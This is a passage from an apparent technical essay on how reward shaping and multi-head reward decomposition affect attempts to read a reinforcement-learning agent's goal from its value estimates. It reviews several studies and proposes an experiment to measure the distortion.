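With either bonus, the combined values peak at B. The task head shows that the first agent expects to reach the exit and the second doesn't, so we can tell that the combined values misrepresent the first agent's goal, while the bonus changed the second agent's goal. The task head could also output 0 because an agent hasn't found the exit yet, but here the other head shows what the second agent gets instead.

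Each head has to estimate value under the policy that the agent follows. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues criticise an earlier design, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which trains each head as if the agent will do whatever is best for that head's reward. For the looping agent, such a task head would output 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as if the agent were about to leave. In their test, an HRA agent stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The gold head's value was calculated as if the agent would fetch some gold afterwards, and the treasure head's value as if it would come back for the treasure. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead choose the next action using the sum of the heads and update every head using that action. They prove that with a table of values, every head then converges to the correct value for the optimal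 policy.

To explain a choice, researchers subtract one action's value on each head from another's. In cell C with a bonus of 0.2, leaving scores 0.19 higher than turning back on the task head and 0.18 lower on the bonus head, so the agent is only 0.01 away from looping. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect this comparison, because its head is −Φ(s) for every action.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added separate heads to SAC, including one for the entropy reward. A simple version performed worse than ordinary SAC, but it did about as well after two corrections to the training. They also measured each term's influence, meaning how much leaving it out changes the adjustment to an action that would most increase the critic's value estimate. A term can have a large value and almost no influence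 if the agent receives about the same amount whatever action it takes.

In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the shaping terms for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may have relied on them too much. An exactly potential-based term with an accurate head would have no influence, so either these terms weren't exactly potential-based or their heads were inaccurate. Inaccurate heads are plausible, because the head for crashing sometimes predicted a positive reward even though crashing only gives a penalty.

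The method requires a reward that is a sum of known terms. When the reward code mixes these terms, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code so that it returns each part separately, although the model could group a shaping term with the task reward. The heads describe only the current policy, so they don't predict what the agent would learn if the designer removed a term and retrained it.

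Some robotics researchers already train critics with separate heads to speed up learning. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic with one head for completing the task and one for grasping. These heads don't separate the rewards well enough to read goals from them. The grasping head combines potential-based shaping with a gripper-switching penalty that isn't potential-based, and the paper's formula for the task head includes an entropy reward.

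Separate heads may also change the agent. *VaDar* (2026) trains a robot's critic on several subgoals at once. In theory, if the weights are fixed and the policy is the same, the subgoal values add up to the value of one combined shaped reward. However, agents trained on the combined reward did not learn as well. An auditor who retrains an agent with separate heads may therefore study a different agent. It would be safer to keep the original agent's policy fixed and train the new heads on recordings of its behavior.

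### Shaping terms presented as explanations

Some methods learn a shaping term and then use it to explain the agent. VRAIL (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) repeatedly fits a simple formula to the agent's value estimates and uses the result as the potential for the next round of training. In the simplest version, the formula is a weighted sum of features whose weights people can read. Kim and colleagues tested VRAIL on Taxi, a small game in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The largest weight went to having the passenger in the taxi, which they describe as a subgoal that the method discovered.

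Presenting this weight as a goal would confuse reward with value, because the weight shows only that reward tends to follow once the passenger is in the taxi. "Subgoal" is a fair name for it, but VRAIL adds shaping to the agent and doesn't remove any from a readout. The added shaping makes the agent's own critic harder to read, because if the potential matched V exactly, the shaped values would all be 0. If the program then fitted the formula to those values without adding the old potential back, the next potential would also be 0 and would no longer explain anything.

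With the weighted sum as a training aid, the agent succeeded in all 10 training runs, compared with 8 of 10 without it, though it took slightly longer on average. With so few runs, the difference in successes could be due to chance.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) builds shaping from attributions, which divide a score among the parts of an input. It argues that this shaping is potential-based, with the running total of the attributions as the potential. But any bonus is the change in its own running total, so the same argument would cover the bonus that makes the corridor agent loop. The guarantee also requires the potential to be 0 at the end of a run, and a running total usually isn't. Attributions that add up to the score still can't change which answer is best, because the total bonus is then proportional to the score.

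### An experiment to measure the distortion

None of these studies measures how far shaping misleads people who infer an agent's goal from its values. Researchers could measure this by training agents on one task with a known goal, such as a grid with a single exit, and varying only the added reward terms. Some agents would get no shaping. Others would get shaping from potentials such as instalments, 2V or random numbers. The rest would get bonuses just below or just above the level that changes the best policy. Each version would need several training runs with different random seeds.

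The researchers would then select agents that behave alike, both on the usual route and in cells they rarely visit. Agents that loop near a bonus couldn't match the others' behaviour, but the experiment should include them to check that a readout can detect a goal that really has changed. People who don't know how the agents were trained would name each agent's goal from its critic, from probes and from a reward inferred by IRL. The unshaped agents are the baseline, because experiments in CoinRun showed that such readings can go wrong without any shaping. The distortion is the extra error for the shaped agents, and it counts only if it exceeds the variation between seeds.

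In theory, the matched agents' critics should differ by Φ, and their advantages should agree. Probes for V and for V − Φ should both succeed whenever the activations encode Φ linearly. IRL should return nearly the same reward for all the matched agents because they behave the same way, so any error would come from the ambiguity of inferring reward from behaviour, not from shaping. Repeating the readings after each correction would show how much of the distortion that correction removes.

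A literature search found no published version of this experiment. Jenner and Gleave come closest. They applied several kinds of shaping to one goal, but examined only the reward and trained no agents on the shaped versions. Allchin trained agents with and without shaping, but probed them for the state of the task, not for a goal. Yu and colleagues compared critics trained with and without an entropy reward on one task, but didn't test what people would conclude about the agent's goal.
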